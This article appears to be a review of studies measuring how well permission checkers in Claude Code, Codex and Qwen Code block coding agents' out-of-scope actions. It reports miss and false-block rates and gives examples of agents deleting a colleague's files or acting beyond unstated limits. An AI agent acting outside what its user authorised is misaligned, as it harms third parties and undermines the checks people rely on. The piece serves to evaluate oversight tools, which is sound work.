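Yang and colleagues looked for the rule that each of the 143 out-of-scope actions had broken. For 132 of them, the rule appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool outputs. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files as well, and the checker approves. According to the answer key, only the user's own files were in scope.

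The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the recorded actions. For example, an added rule might allow the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belong to a particular person and project, without listing the individual files.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rules stated |
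|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% (two runs) | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, although the change in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance. The statements must have helped the checkers tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones, because a checker that had only become more cautious would have blocked more authorised actions. Most of the original labels were therefore an unfair measure of how well a checker applies the user's rules, since a human approver with the same information would also have had to guess.

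There are two reasons not to dismiss all the original misses. The first is that Anthropic's own standard is stricter than the user's literal words. Under its instructions, whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", auto mode should block the deletion of remote branches, because the user may have meant only local ones. By that standard, approving a deletion of uncertain scope is a mistake. But a checker that applied the standard consistently would also block deletions that the answer key permits, and the benchmark would count those as false blocks. The benchmark gives no credit for asking the user, which is the sensible response.

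The other reason is that models could partly guess the unstated rules. Yang and colleagues also gave the same set of actions to nine models in ten configurations. Without the rules, the best configuration blocked 71% of out-of-scope actions and 30% of authorised ones. It may have relied on ordinary workplace conventions, such as leaving other people's property alone.

The colleague also loses the files even if nobody stated the rule. The 54% is therefore useful for estimating how often harm gets through when requests are vague and limits are unstated, but it is a poor measure of how well the checker follows limits it knows.

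Some failures remained after the researchers stated the rules. In one of the two Codex runs, the checker rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effects were limited or reversible. OpenAI designed Auto-review to weigh risk against authorisation, so these approvals may follow its policy. They count as misses if "dangerous" means "outside the user's permission", but may not if it means "likely to cause serious damage".

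Other failures came from missing evidence. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool output that the checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't receive. Across the ten configurations, adding tool outputs reduced misses only when the rules were explicit, from 9% to 2%. Under the original requests, the miss rate was 58% without tool outputs and 62% with them.

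The 8% to 26% figures are close to a best case. Yang and colleagues derived the statements from the answer key, so the statements were complete and correct, which users' instructions rarely are. When the agents themselves received the statements and repeated the tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The clearer instructions removed the danger before any checker had to act, so those runs can't show how many dangerous actions the checkers would miss.

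Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, took more care to make the labels fair. They presented the same operation with different evidence of authorisation, some of it valid and some not. Three security experts labelled each case using exactly the information the checkers would receive, and all three agreed on 186 of the 200 cases. Two of the eight checkers tested matched all 160 labels in the test set, while another allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. Auto mode was not among the eight, but the result shows that some models can judge authorisation well when given the evidence.

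### When a broken checker looks safe

A checker can have a low miss rate without recognising the danger. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. However, Opus 5.5 had refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. For Codex and Qwen Code, stronger models did not reduce misses.

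Jing and colleagues found a similar problem. When they asked one small model for a detailed, structured review, it blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of those blocks happened because its reply was unusable. It also allowed only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. Reports of a miss rate should therefore include the false-alarm rate and the number of cases in which the checker gave no verdict.

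### Why the published rates differ

Claude Code's default checker varied considerably when it judged the same actions repeatedly. Yang and colleagues recorded three sets of its verdicts on the same 24 out-of-scope actions under the original requests. It missed 13 (54%), 10 (42%) and 16 (67%) of them. At least six verdicts must have changed between the second and third sets. The three counts vary about as much as they would if each verdict were a coin toss, so many of the verdicts were probably borderline.

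This variation makes the apparent improvement from April to November doubtful. The classifier missed 70% of unsafe actions in AmPermBench and 54% in the later study, which is the fair comparison because both figures exclude file edits that skip the classifier. The later study had only 24 actions, so chance could explain the difference. The agent, checker model, product version and labelling method had all changed as well.

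The gap between the 52 real actions (17%) and AmPermBench (70%) is much too large to be chance. A new product version is an unlikely explanation, because the tests took place within weeks of each other, probably with the same checker model. The tests differ mainly in their cases. Anthropic's set contains actions that somebody recognised as overstepping, whereas AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side and often leaves out the rule that separates them. Ji and colleagues also attribute the gap to the workload and don't regard it as evidence against Anthropic's measurement.

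We can't draw such a conclusion about the 17% and the 11% for planted commands. Their confidence intervals overlap, and Anthropic changed the checker between March and August. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so they may have been easier.

The name "auto mode" refers to more than one checker. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the default classifier model is Sonnet 5, and many sessions now send actions to Anthropic's servers for review. Yang and colleagues instead tested the classifier that Claude Code itself calls. Another evaluation, *Shall We Approve?* (2026), ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. A miss rate is hard to compare with others if it is published without the product version and checker model.

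The miss rate that users experience also depends on how often each kind of danger arises. If auto mode misses 11% of obviously dangerous actions and 54% of those that break an unstated rule, it misses about 15% overall when a tenth of dangerous actions are of the second kind, and about 33% when half are. None of the six results gives the real proportion. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents overstepped at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but it gave them deliberately incomplete instructions and measured what they attempted, not what a checker let through.
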